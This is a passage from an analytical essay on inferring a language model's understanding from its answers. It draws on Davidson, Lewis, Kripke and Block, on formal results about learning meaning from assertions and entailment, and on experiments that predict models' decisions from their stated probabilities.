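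The principle of charity favours the first interpretation, which attributes no mistakes to the model. But Davidson's version of the principle aims to make speakers intelligible, which sometimes means attributing false beliefs to them. If the model said that Sydney was Australia's capital, the second interpretation would make it right, but it would still be more sensible to suppose that the model had made a common mistake about Australia. Davidson also thought that some cases have no right answer. If someone calls emeralds "blue", we can say that she means green by "blue" or that she is wrong about the colour of emeralds, and he held that no fact settles which is correct.

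How much the principle helps with language models is debatable. Davidson defends it by arguing that interpretation is impossible without a great deal of agreement. As Ellis explains, this makes assuming agreement a good strategy for an interpreter, because interpretation would fail without agreement anyway. It doesn't show that there is agreement. We have an independent reason to expect agreement from a language model, because it learned from what people wrote. But a system that merely repeated human sentences would also seem to agree with us.

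Davidson's interpreter also relies on seeing what the speaker sees. She works out what "Es regnet" means by noticing that the German speaker accepts it when it is raining nearby. She can't do this with a model that receives only text. If the model accepts images, she can show it photographs of rain, but she can't show it in any comparable way that Vienna is a capital.

Unlike the case of the shifted cities, this one affects what we should say about a target. If a model takes "capital" to mean "largest city", it will misunderstand "Australia moved its capital to Canberra in 1927", however many European capitals it gets right. To test for this, an observer should ask about countries such as Australia and Turkey, where the capital isn't the largest city.

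### Doubts about attributing beliefs to AI systems

Some philosophers object to attributing any beliefs to AI systems because of this kind of indeterminacy. David Chalmers has suggested that researchers aim for "thought logging", which would turn a system's internal processes into a running record of what it believes, wants and intends. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference paper, replies that several incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may make equally good sense of the same agent. If so, the log's contents will depend on the interpreter's choices. The paper concludes that we must either find stricter constraints that leave only one interpretation or give up the idea that a system has beliefs because it can be interpreted in a certain way.

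In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* (2026), DeVita objects that a useful explanation of a system's behaviour may not describe what is going on inside it. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's movements, and perhaps predict them well, by saying that it wants to find the dust, but that doesn't describe its internal workings. The same could be true of an explanation that credits a language model with knowledge. Chalmers's compromise is to speak of "quasi-beliefs", which help to explain behaviour without committing us to a full psychology.

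DeVita's argument is a fair warning against treating good predictions as proof, but it seems to me wrong if it implies that they are worthless.

The indeterminacy objection is narrower than it may appear. It applies to people as much as to machines, and few conclude from it that people have no beliefs. The rival sets of beliefs also all credit the agent with understanding the sentences it accepts. An observer could be unsure whether a model believes that Canberra is a seat of government or that it is a large city, and still be confident that the model understands "Canberra is the capital of Australia" in some way. The observer would not know whether the model understands the sentence as English speakers do.

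### Sentences that nobody will ever use

The rival interpretations so far have covered the same sentences, but another problem concerns sentences that never come up. Lewis (1992), in *Meaning Without Use*, points out that hardly anyone writes a sentence of more than a hundred words. Yet English has infinitely many sentences, and only finitely many have a million words or fewer, so almost all are longer than that. If sentences get their meanings from how we use them, it is hard to see how the unused ones get any.

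Lewis's own theory faced this problem. He held that a community uses a language when its members, by convention, try to utter its sentences only if they are true in that language, and expect others to do the same. Stephen Schiffer asked him to consider English alongside a language that gives the same meaning to every sentence anyone uses but wildly different meanings to the rest. Nobody utters the unused sentences, so nobody utters them falsely in either language, and the convention fits both.

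Lewis first tried to solve this with probabilities. He said that people trust a sentence S of a language L to the extent that hearing it would be evidence of its truth, which is the extent to which the ratio

P(S is uttered | S is true in L) / P(S is uttered | S is false in L)

is greater than 1. This ratio can exceed 1 even if both probabilities are minute. John Hawthorne objected in 1990 that for long enough sentences the probabilities are exactly zero, so the ratio is undefined. Lewis disagreed, because we consider a million-word sentence even less likely than a thousand-word one, which would make no sense if both had a probability of zero. But he came to think that his solution failed for a different reason. If somebody did utter an enormous, tangled sentence, we would assume that they were trying to win a bet, set a record or hold up a debate. Whether the sentence was true would have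 almost nothing to do with it, so the ratio would be about 1.

Lewis's new answer was extrapolation. Use gives meanings to the sentences we use, those meanings determine the rules of the language, and the rules give meanings to all the other sentences. But many sets of rules fit the sentences we use. For example, one could take an ordinary grammar of English and add that any expression containing "cabbage" more than forty times is a sentence meaning that God is great. Lewis calls such a grammar "bent" and an ordinary one "straight". He thinks we can easily tell them apart, and that extrapolating just means continuing with the straight rules. Because the part of English we use is large and varied, he hopes that all the straight grammars that fit it also agree about the rest, though he admits there is no guarantee.

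This answer requires Lewis to treat the distinction between straight rules and others as basic, which he is prepared to do. He can't use the natural explanation, that a straight rule is one we can state briefly in our own language, because he needs the distinction to explain what gives our language its meaning, and the explanation would be circular.

Lewis also considers whether people might have a bent grammar in their brains. He thinks the straight grammar would still give the right meanings, since otherwise every claim about the meaning of an unused sentence would be "risky speculation about the secret workings of the brain". That is reasonable if the question is what English sentences mean, but asking whether a particular model understands a sentence is asking about the model's workings, or at least about how it would respond. A model with the cabbage rule would misunderstand a sentence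 with forty-one cabbages, because the sentence would keep its ordinary English meaning. Extrapolation therefore gives the interpretation the model ought to reach for the target, which may differ from the one it will reach.

Hawthorne imagined two people whose languages differ only in sentences too long for either of them to utter, so they talk to each other without difficulty. He took this as a counterexample to the view that convention settles which language people speak, and he published another reply to Lewis in 1993. According to Keiser's *On Meaning Without Use* (2021), philosophers still commonly regard the problem as a serious threat to theories that explain meaning by use. Keiser disagrees, and says the two people share a language, which consists of the sentences on which they agree.

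Keiser asks why we should think that a public language contains unusable sentences. The usual reason is that its grammar generates them, so she considers where the grammar might come from. If it comes from patterns in the sentences people use, as Lewis thought, or if its rules are themselves conventions, then use indirectly settles the meanings of the unused sentences too. The grammar might instead be a set of rules in speakers' minds. It would then explain which sentences speakers can produce and interpret, and Keiser counts all of those as used, even if no one ever utters them. The grammar would have nothing further to explain. She adds that beings with better memories than ours might learn the same sentences by rote, without a grammar.

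Keiser's proposal works well for a shared language, but it can't help an observer trying to find out what a model understands. By her definition, a sentence that nobody has uttered belongs to the used part of a speaker's language if the speaker could interpret it. The observer would therefore have to know whether the model could interpret the target sentence before knowing whether that sentence belonged to the used part.

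### Rules that agree on every case so far

Lewis traces the difficulty with extrapolation to Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, which illustrates it with arithmetic. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, you answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, "quus", which Kripke defines as follows:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

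Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. The sceptic asks what makes it true that you meant addition, and that the right answer is 125 and not 5. Saying that you learned to add by counting doesn't settle this, because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

An observer can rule out quus, a rule that matches addition only for numbers below 57, by asking a model for 68 + 57. But that answer doesn't rule out a similar rule that departs from addition only above a million, and any finite set of answers will fit some such rule. Kripke's sceptic asks what could make one rule the right one even if we knew everything about the speaker. The observer only needs to know which rules a model is likely to have.

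We have no reason to expect a model to follow the forty-cabbage rule, because nothing in its training would produce it. Other irregularities are more plausible. Some models learned to describe Daphne Barrington when given her name but could not name her when given the description, a limit that few people would have predicted from their correct answers. Developers may also train a model to respond differently on certain subjects. An observer will therefore learn more from testing cases where training might produce an irregularity, such as rare words, unusual word orders and sensitive topics, than from asking more questions like those the model has already answered.

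### A machine that looks up its answers

All these speakers misunderstand something, or at least understand it differently. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that would answer every question sensibly but, Block argues, would have no intelligence. He uses it to argue against the view that intelligence in conversation is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says.

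Only finitely many conversations are short enough for people to type in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list all of those in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by giving that party the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, a machine randomly picks a conversation on the list that begins with that sentence and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would do as well as Aunt Bertha in an hour's conversation, but Block says that it has the intelligence of a toaster and that all the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

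Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but once we know his method, we no longer take his play as evidence of his intelligence. He doesn't think this applies to every machine people design. If programmers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own.

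*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not to its internal processes. A pragmatist about understanding could also insist that a machine that would respond properly to every sentence understands them all. Most people will find that hard to believe of a machine that only matches strings. If they are right, then behaviour, however good, does not logically guarantee understanding, and the machine is a counterexample to premise 2 read strictly. It isn't a counterexample to predictions about further answers, because someone who heard the machine discuss Vienna sensibly would correctly expect it to discuss Austria sensibly too.

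One objection to Block's machine of stored conversations is that nobody could build it. Block cites an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence *is*, which a merely possible machine can refute. He also suggests ways to make the machine smaller. The programmers could store the conversations as a branching tree to avoid repetition, restrict the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English, or combine a modest number of stored conversations with simple tricks for changing the subject. But he accepts that these savings only delay the point at which the list becomes too large.

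If the argument is read as probabilistic, the size of the list matters, because a machine that cannot exist is unlikely to explain anyone's answers. The same limit applies to language models. Even ten trillion words of training text contain at most 500 billion twenty-word sentences, or one for every 2,000 of Block's 10¹⁵ sentences, so a model can't handle a wide range of unusual sentences by memory alone.

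This is less reassuring when an observer has tried only a few sentences, because people don't choose questions at random. They tend to ask familiar ones, such as what the capital of Austria is. A model might have memorized answers to nearly everything an observer thinks of asking and still answer other questions badly, much like Block's smaller machine with its stored conversations and tricks. Describing models in more neutral terms doesn't remove this possibility. Instead of saying that a model knows something, DeVita proposes describing a state that links a query, stored information and an output, but Block's machine has such states too.

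### Choosing sentences that a list would not contain

Probability theory shows how much an observer can learn from different sentences. Suppose the model has either a general competence or a memorized list. With a general competence, it answers 95% of yes/no questions correctly, whether or not they are familiar. With a memorized list, it answers 95% of the questions on the list correctly and guesses the others, getting half of them right. Suppose also that the observer initially gives general competence a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

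Each correct answer multiplies the odds of general competence over a list by the ratio of the answer's probability given general competence to its probability given a list. If the question is on the list, this ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, so a hundred correct answers to such questions leave the probability of general competence at 20%. If the question can't be on the list, the ratio is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9. Seven correct answers in a row then multiply the odds by about 89, which raises the probability to 96%.

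In practice, the observer won't know exactly what is on the list. Let m be the probability that the list contains a given question. A model with a list then answers correctly with probability 0.95m + 0.5(1 − m). The table shows how many correct answers in a row it takes to raise the probability of general competence from 20% to at least 95%.

| Probability that the question is on the list | Factor for each correct answer | Correct answers needed |
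|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | No number is enough |
| 99% | 1.005 | 913 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 90 |
| 50% | 1.31 | 17 |
| 0% | 1.9 | 7 |

Correct answers to seven questions that can't be on the list are therefore stronger evidence of general competence than correct answers to nine hundred that almost certainly are. The choice of questions also matters more than the observer's initial opinion. An observer who initially gave general competence a probability of 1% would need twelve correct answers to unfamiliar questions instead of seven.

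Errors count for more than successes. A wrong answer to an unfamiliar question multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.5, or one tenth, so seven correct answers and one wrong one leave the probability at 69%. Questions that are hard to guess also tell us far more than yes/no questions. If a guesser would be right 1% of the time and a competent model 95% of the time, a single correct answer raises the probability from 20% to 96%. The question mustn't contain its own answer, since a model could then copy it.

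The calculation treats the tests as independent, which they may not be. A model could have a rule that covers every sentence about capitals but lack general competence. Seven unfamiliar questions about capitals would not distinguish it from a generally competent model. That doesn't matter if the target is also about capitals, but if it is about rivers or treaties, some of the questions should be too.

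Test questions can't distinguish between two interpretations that predict the same answers to all of them. Suppose an observer thinks a model is 200 times as likely to understand every sentence as to fail only on those that mention more than forty cabbages. Both interpretations make correct answers equally probable on all other sentences, so however many of those the model gets right, the observer should still think the first interpretation is 200 times as likely. An observer who started out thinking the two were equally likely should still think so too.

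## Formal results on recovering meaning from assertions

The number of answers needed to rule out rival interpretations depends partly on the language. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues proved in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021) that a finite number of answers is always enough for some artificial languages, but that no finite number is always enough for others.

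The formal work followed up a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller about a learner that reads vast amounts of computer code but never sees a program run. Bender and Koller argued that it couldn't learn what the code does. One reply was that it could learn from the tests programmers write, such as `x = 3; assert x == 3`. Because programmers expect their tests to pass, the tests show which expressions have the same value.

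### Expressions, queries and emulation

An *expression* is a string of symbols that has a value, such as "2+2". Its *context* is the text on either side of it. In "2+2+4", the expression "2+2" has nothing on its left and "+4" on its right. The *denotation* of an expression is its value in a given context, so the denotation of "2+2" here is 4. A string that makes no sense in a context, such as "+" on its own, has a null denotation.

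An *assertion query* asks whether two expressions have the same denotation in a given context. The learner gets a truthful yes or no, but not the denotation itself. It can ask about any expressions, which gives it far more help than ordinary text would.

Merrill and colleagues use *emulation* as a stand-in for understanding. A program μ takes an expression, makes a finite number of queries and produces a representation of the expression, such as a number. A second program δ, which can't make queries, then takes two representations and a context and determines whether the two expressions have the same denotation in that context. A class of languages can be emulated if a single μ and a single δ always give the correct answer for every language in the class. The learner therefore has to recover only how expressions relate to one another, so this notion of understanding is close to the view that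 meaning is inferential role.

The learner was meant to represent a language model reading human text, but the proofs also apply if it represents an observer who asks a model which expressions are equal.

### When every expression has a fixed value

A language is *strongly transparent* if each expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. Merrill and colleagues proved that such languages can be emulated. To represent an expression, the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries whether each one has the same value as the expression. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the list as the representation. The search always ends because it eventually reaches the expression itself.

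In a language with only the symbols 1, 2, 3, 4 and +, the list of strings starts with the empty string at position 0, followed by the five single symbols, then all pairs of symbols, and so on.

| Expression | First string with the same value | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| 2+1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2+2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1+3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4+4 | 4+4 | 129 |
| 2+3+3 | 4+4 | 129 |

Two expressions are equal exactly when they have the same value. Since "2+2" has the value 4 wherever it appears, the learner can make all its comparisons without surrounding text. A similar procedure works for other relations, including entailment, but it represents an expression as a table of comparisons that grows exponentially with the expression's length.

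This result is weaker than it may sound. We can't tell from the number 129 that "4+4" is eight, because all the same equalities would hold if every numeral stood for ten times its usual value, just as the same assents fitted Davidson's shifted cities. The search may also need up to 12 million queries for an expression of ten symbols, even in this tiny language.

More importantly for the three-premise argument, the learner asks about the same expression it is trying to understand, so every target is also an evidence sentence. The proof doesn't assume that the language is compositional, so it gives no reason to think that learning about "2+2" and "1+3" helps with "2+3". To show that it helps, we still need evidence that the speaker works out sentences from their parts.

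### When context changes the value

In most programming languages, a variable can have different values in different places, as "it" does in English. To show the effect of this, Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small languages based on Python. Each program states a number n, defines `leq()` as "n is less than M", and prints either `leq()` or `True`. M is a hidden constant that can be any whole number or infinity, and each value of M gives a different language.

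A learner that doesn't know M can ask whether `leq()` equals `True` when n is 10, when it is 1,000 and when it is a million. Suppose the answer is always yes. If M is infinite, the two expressions are equal in every program. If M is 1,000,001, they stop being equal once n reaches 1,000,001. The learner gets the same answers in both cases and so builds the same representations, which means that whatever it concludes about larger values of n is wrong for one of the two languages. No finite number of queries is enough to fix this, because M could always be just above the largest n the learner has tried.

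This resembles Kripke's quus puzzle in that the learner can't be certain which rule is right, though here the learner knows what form the rival rules take.

None of the programs is hard to run for someone who knows M. The proof also requires n to be unlimited. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can learn everything it needs about M with about 20 queries, by repeatedly halving the range. So a language in which context changes the value of expressions may still be learnable.

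The theorem also concerns only conclusions that are certain. Suppose a learner initially gives a 50% probability to an infinite M and 1% to a finite M above a million. Once it finds that `leq()` is true when n is a million, it can rule out every smaller M, and the probability that M is infinite rises to 98%. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out reaching a probable conclusion about a model. Merrill and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of emulation to future work.

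### From code to English

Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages. They expect English to be harder than their programs, partly because the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on things outside the text. But English text contains more than equalities, since it also shows how often people say things and what they say next. Many models now learn from images and human ratings too.

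Disagreement among writers is another difficulty. Merrill and colleagues consider a corpus in which two expressions count as equal if *any* of the writers would equate them. Even infinitely many queries could not then settle which expressions mean the same. If all the text came from one writer who asserted only what held in every situation she considered possible, both theorems would still apply. Questioning a single model is closer to this single-writer case, provided the model's answers are consistent.

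### Training models on logic

In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary training can achieve what the first theorem allows. They used a language of logical formulas built from T (true), F (false), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and ¬ (not). The training text was about 819 million equations between formulas of equal value, such as (T∧F)=(F∨F). T and F never stood alone on one side of an equation, so the text never stated outright that a formula was true.

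The researchers trained two models of about 87 million parameters each. One, built like GPT-2, predicted the next symbol. The other, built like RoBERTa, filled in hidden symbols.

They then changed the language so that an expression's value could depend on its context. The grammar stayed the same, but (¬T) now turned every T in the expression beside it into F, and (¬F) turned every F into T. For instance, ((¬T)∨(T∨F)) is ordinarily true but is false in the changed language, because the T in its second half counts as F.

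For each language, a probe predicted from the models' activations whether two new formulas had the same value. The researchers also tested the models without a probe, by checking whether a model gave T or F the higher probability when completing an equation. Untrained models scored 50%, the same as guessing.

| Accuracy (%) | Next-symbol model, fixed values | Next-symbol model, changing values | Hidden-symbol model, fixed values | Hidden-symbol model, changing values |
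|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple probe | 98.8 | 79.9 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| More flexible probe | 100.0 | 82.5 | 63.8 | 49.7 |
| Direct test | 97.0 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 50.4 |

The figures for fixed values are good evidence that a model can learn to evaluate new formulas from equalities alone. The lower figures for changing values don't confirm the impossibility theorem, because a complete formula still has a single value in the changed language and only its parts vary with what is next to them. The experiment suggests that such parts make new sentences harder to evaluate, a more modest claim but one more relevant to premise 3. The size of the effect is uncertain, since one of the five runs in the 82.5% average stayed near 50%.

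The next-symbol model's success also depended on having trivial equations such as a=a in its training text. When each equation a=b appeared only in that form, the simple probe scored 50.5%, and adding the reversed equation b=a made no difference. Adding a=a and b=b instead raised the score to 92.7%, and adding all three raised it to 98.8%. People hardly ever write "Vienna is Vienna", so English text doesn't systematically provide this help.

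### Superman and Yuri Gagarin

Wu and colleagues also proved that English is not strongly transparent, using a standard example from philosophy. "Superman" and "Clark Kent" name the same person, but "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true while "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false. If both names had the same fixed meaning in every context, and the meaning of a sentence came from the meanings of its parts, swapping the names would never change whether a sentence is true. Philosophers call contexts like "Lois Lane believes" *referentially opaque*.

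To test whether models represent this, the researchers swapped names for descriptions. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" aren't, because she may not know that he went to space. Probes on GPT-2-XL and BERT-large classified such pairs perfectly, but they could do so from the verb alone. The researchers then joined the two kinds of clause, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed only one half. The probes had to detect which half had changed, and accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large.

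The result for English is weak evidence about what text can teach, because these models are very old and small by current standards and a simple probe can miss information that a model has. In the logic experiment, for example, the hidden-symbol model failed the simple probe but scored 95.4% on the direct test.

More recent work on a different part of English is more encouraging. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) reports that text-only models with about 400 million parameters can learn the meaning of paired-focus constructions such as "not to mention". The models learned the meaning much later in training than the grammatical form. Smaller models, and models trained on only about as much text as a person encounters, did clearly worse.

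### Recovering entailment from what people leave out

People reveal something about meaning by what they choose not to say. For example, someone who has just said "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I have a cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* that one can use such choices to recover which sentences entail which from an ideal model, which has learned the exact probability of every text.

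They begin with an unrealistic speaker who picks at random from the sentences she believes. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when

p(xy) = p(xx),

which means that a speaker who has said x is as likely to say y next as to repeat x. Suppose that John has no cats, one cat or two, with equal probability, and that the speaker knows which. She can say "at least one", say "at least two" or stop, and chooses at random among the options that aren't false. The probability of "at least two" followed by "at least one" is 1/27, and so is the probability of "at least two" said twice. The first sentence therefore entails the second. In the other direction, "at least one" followed by "at least two" has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, while "at least one" said twice has a probability of 12%. There is no entailment, because John may have only one cat.

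Real speakers try to be informative without going on too long. The main proof covers speakers who weigh the information in a sentence against the cost of saying it, and who gain nothing by saying what their listener already knows. Merrill and colleagues call them Gricean speakers, after H. P. Grice. For them, the test is whether

p(xy) / p(x, stop) = p(yy) / p(y, stop).

Each side is a ratio that compares saying y with stopping. On the right, the speaker has already said y, so repeating it adds no information and only its cost matters. If x entails y, the same is true on the left, so the two ratios are equal. The researchers later added a correction saying that the ratios may also be equal for rare pairs of sentences that nearly contradict each other.

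The test is hard to use in practice. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but the test depends on texts in which somebody says the same thing twice. These texts are so rare that a model can predict ordinary text very well and still get their probabilities badly wrong.

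They also proved that such a test exists for any kind of speaker, as long as any two candidate meanings differ in how likely they make some text. The proof doesn't show how to find the test, and the difference may lie in texts that almost nobody writes, such as those that would separate Lewis's straight grammars from his bent ones.

### A signal in the wrong direction

In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried the test on real models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Their score was the logarithm of the left-hand ratio minus the logarithm of the right-hand one. According to the theory, it should be near zero when x entails y and higher otherwise.

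The score distinguished entailed pairs from others better than chance on four standard collections of sentence pairs, but the entailed pairs had the *higher* scores. Models that were better at predicting text generally showed this reversed pattern more clearly. Removing contradictory pairs didn't change the overall result.

One likely problem was the assumption that people avoid redundancy. The researchers searched books, reviews, news and other text for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. After they removed mistakes by hand, such sentences made up 0.24% of the Wikipedia sample and 1.88% of one collection of news. They roughly calculated that a Gricean speaker would produce one at most about once in 22,000 sentences. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, as when a customer complains of a lemon in his beer and adds "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries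 or conclusions, as when a restaurant review lists what was wrong with the oysters and ends by calling them disappointing.

Speakers might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something the first time. Merrill and colleagues adjusted the test for this, but the result was still reversed. They think the reversal is more likely to come from explanations. A conclusion is easier to take in after the speaker has given the reasons for it, so she may be more likely to state it even though it adds nothing new.

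This might also explain why sentences with "and" and "or" were an exception, with the original test working better than the reversed one. "I saw James" entails "I saw James or Olivia", but it doesn't prepare the listener for Olivia, and hardly anyone would continue that way. The sentence that joins Vienna being the capital of Austria to ytterbium being paramagnetic is an extreme example. The researchers present the explanation as preliminary and note that errors in the models' probabilities could also have reversed the result.

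The models' probabilities therefore contain information about entailment, but someone using the 2022 theory to interpret them would usually draw the wrong conclusion.

### What the words alone leave open

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, set a limit on how often anyone could recover what a speaker meant from an utterance without its context. Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance and C the context. Then

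H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

The left-hand side is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who has only the utterance. It equals the uncertainty that would remain even in context, plus the uncertainty that the context would remove. The greater it is, the lower the limit on how often any method can identify the correct meaning, however much text the method has learned from. For example, if people used "bat" equally often for the animal and the sports equipment, someone given only that word could be right at most half the time.

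Cheng and Cotterell tested this on about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, and they had done so in a fifth of the lines. The calculated upper limit on accuracy in identifying the pronoun was about 93%. A simple rule of using the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessing "I" was 85% accurate, and decoders using the activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters did little better.

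Cheng and Cotterell point out that their conclusion resembles the 2021 one, although they reached it differently. In both cases the learner lacks information from outside the text. But their definition of context includes the earlier conversation, which a chatbot can normally read, so the limit on how much meaning a chatbot can recover should be higher in conversation. The limit should also be high for a sentence like "Austria is the capital of Vienna", which means much the same thing whoever utters it.

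### Which targets need their own evidence

Premise 3 of the argument therefore depends on the language as well as on the model. Suppose a model works out what a sentence means from its words. If every word contributed the same thing wherever it appeared, an observer could learn from a few sentences containing "Vienna" and "capital" how the model would handle those words in any other sentence. English comes close to this in plain statements about places, so it is fairly safe to infer that a model that understands "Vienna is the capital of Austria" also understands "Austria is the capital of Vienna".

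The inference is riskier when the target sentence puts familiar words in a context that affects what they contribute to its meaning. Vienna is the city where Schubert was born, but a tourist can believe that Vienna is the capital of Austria without believing that the city where Schubert was born is the capital of Austria. A model could answer every direct question about Vienna correctly and still treat these as the same belief. An observer needs to include sentences about what people believe in the evidence to find out whether the model understands them.

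## Experiments that predict a model's unseen answers from its seen ones

An observer can also use some of a model's answers to predict others and check how often the predictions are right. This tests the inference from seen answers to unseen ones directly, without a theory of what understanding is.

Smolin and Wilder infer a single hidden number from some of a model's answers and test how well it predicts the rest. They interpret this number as the model's degree of belief in some unknown fact.

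### Sixteen answers about each case

They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, each case was the profile of a real patient from an American health survey, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, each case was a transcript of Werewolf, a party game whose players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the unknown fact was whether a particular player was one. In the third, each case was a description of a social science experiment, and the unknown fact was whether the average response would be higher in condition A than in condition B.

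For each case, a model produced 16 outputs. One was a numerical probability, and two were choices from five options, ranging for example from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes/no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease. One of these came without further instructions, and the other 12 used three framings with four thresholds each. In the first framing, the model had to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least t. In the second, it could accept a bet that won r points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. In the third, the penalty for missing a sick patient was r times the penalty for screening a healthy one. Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19 and t to 1/(r + 1), which gives thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. For a given r, someone who cared only about the average result would make the same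 decision in all three framings.

Let z be the model's degree of belief that the patient has the disease, from 0 to 1. For each yes/no decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit P(yes to j | z) = α_j + β_j × logit z, with β_j > 0,

where logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. A higher degree of belief therefore always makes "yes" more likely. The numbers α_j and β_j determine where the model switches from "no" to "yes" and how sharply. The stated probability varies around z according to

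stated probability ~ Beta(zφ, (1 − z)φ),

a distribution whose average is z and whose spread shrinks as φ grows. A similar formula covers the two ratings. The crucial assumption is that once z is fixed, the 16 outputs are independent, so anything that links one answer to another has to go through z.

For each model and domain, the researchers used four fifths of the cases to fit these formulas and estimate how common each value of z was. In the remaining fifth, they inferred z from the three probability judgements and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the judgements.

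### A small example

Suppose z can only be 5%, 20% or 50%, each equally likely at first. The model screens a patient when the threshold is 10% but not when it is 20%. We want to predict whether it will accept a bet that wins two points if the patient has kidney disease and loses one point otherwise. The bet breaks even at a probability of 33.3%.

To predict answers in an unfamiliar framing, Smolin and Wilder use a version of the formula that includes the threshold τ:

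logit P(yes | z) = α + β × (logit z − logit τ).

With α = 0 and β = 2, the probabilities are as follows.

| Degree of belief | Screens at 10% | Doesn't screen at 20% | Both | Updated probability of this degree of belief | Accepts the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.18 | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

Each entry in the "both" column is the product of the two entries before it, and dividing it by the column's total gives the updated probability. The chance that the model accepts the bet is then 0.27 × 0.01 + 0.64 × 0.20 + 0.09 × 0.80, or about 20%, down from the 34% the observer would have estimated before seeing the two decisions. The probability she expects the model to state also falls, from 25% to 19%.

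### How good the predictions were

Smolin and Wilder measured ranking accuracy, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order when the model's actual answers to them differed. Guessing scores 0.5. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra. Scores broadly followed general ability, with less capable models scoring much lower than the most capable ones, which scored between roughly 0.8 and 0.95. For the most capable models, the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. Adding a second hidden number or more flexible curves hardly changed the results.

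The method also worked in settings the researchers hadn't fitted it to. They fitted the formulas to two framings and predicted answers in the third, did the same with domains, and then predicted answers where both the framing and the domain were new. For the strongest models, ranking accuracy on these yes/no decisions stayed close to 1, and the predictions accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. Weaker models became much harder to predict.

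One reason is that weaker models treated equivalent framings differently, often needing a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. GPT-5.6 Terra, by contrast, switched close to the threshold it had been told to use. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models still have degrees of belief, because their answers in every framing rise and fall with z, but may not hold them as probabilities.

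For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive accuracy of all the other outputs combined. An observer can therefore predict such a model's decision about a patient nearly as well by asking it one question.

How well one answer predicts another also depends on whether both come from the same conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases five times, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning they followed. Answers to the same case usually predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning.

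### Many questions, one fact

All 16 outputs for a case concern the same unknown fact. The study therefore supports inferring one expression of a belief from another, such as inferring that a model would accept a bet that a patient has kidney disease from its statement "This patient probably has kidney disease". It doesn't show that a model's answers about kidney disease predict its answers about kidneys. In the Vienna example, if a model calls Vienna the capital of Austria, an observer could infer that it would also bet on this, but not that it understands "Austria is the capital of Vienna".

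This limit also applies to the successful transfer between domains. When the researchers moved from patients to Werewolf, they reused the relation between degrees of belief and decisions, but they still had to infer z for each player from the model's answers about that player.

### From one subject to another

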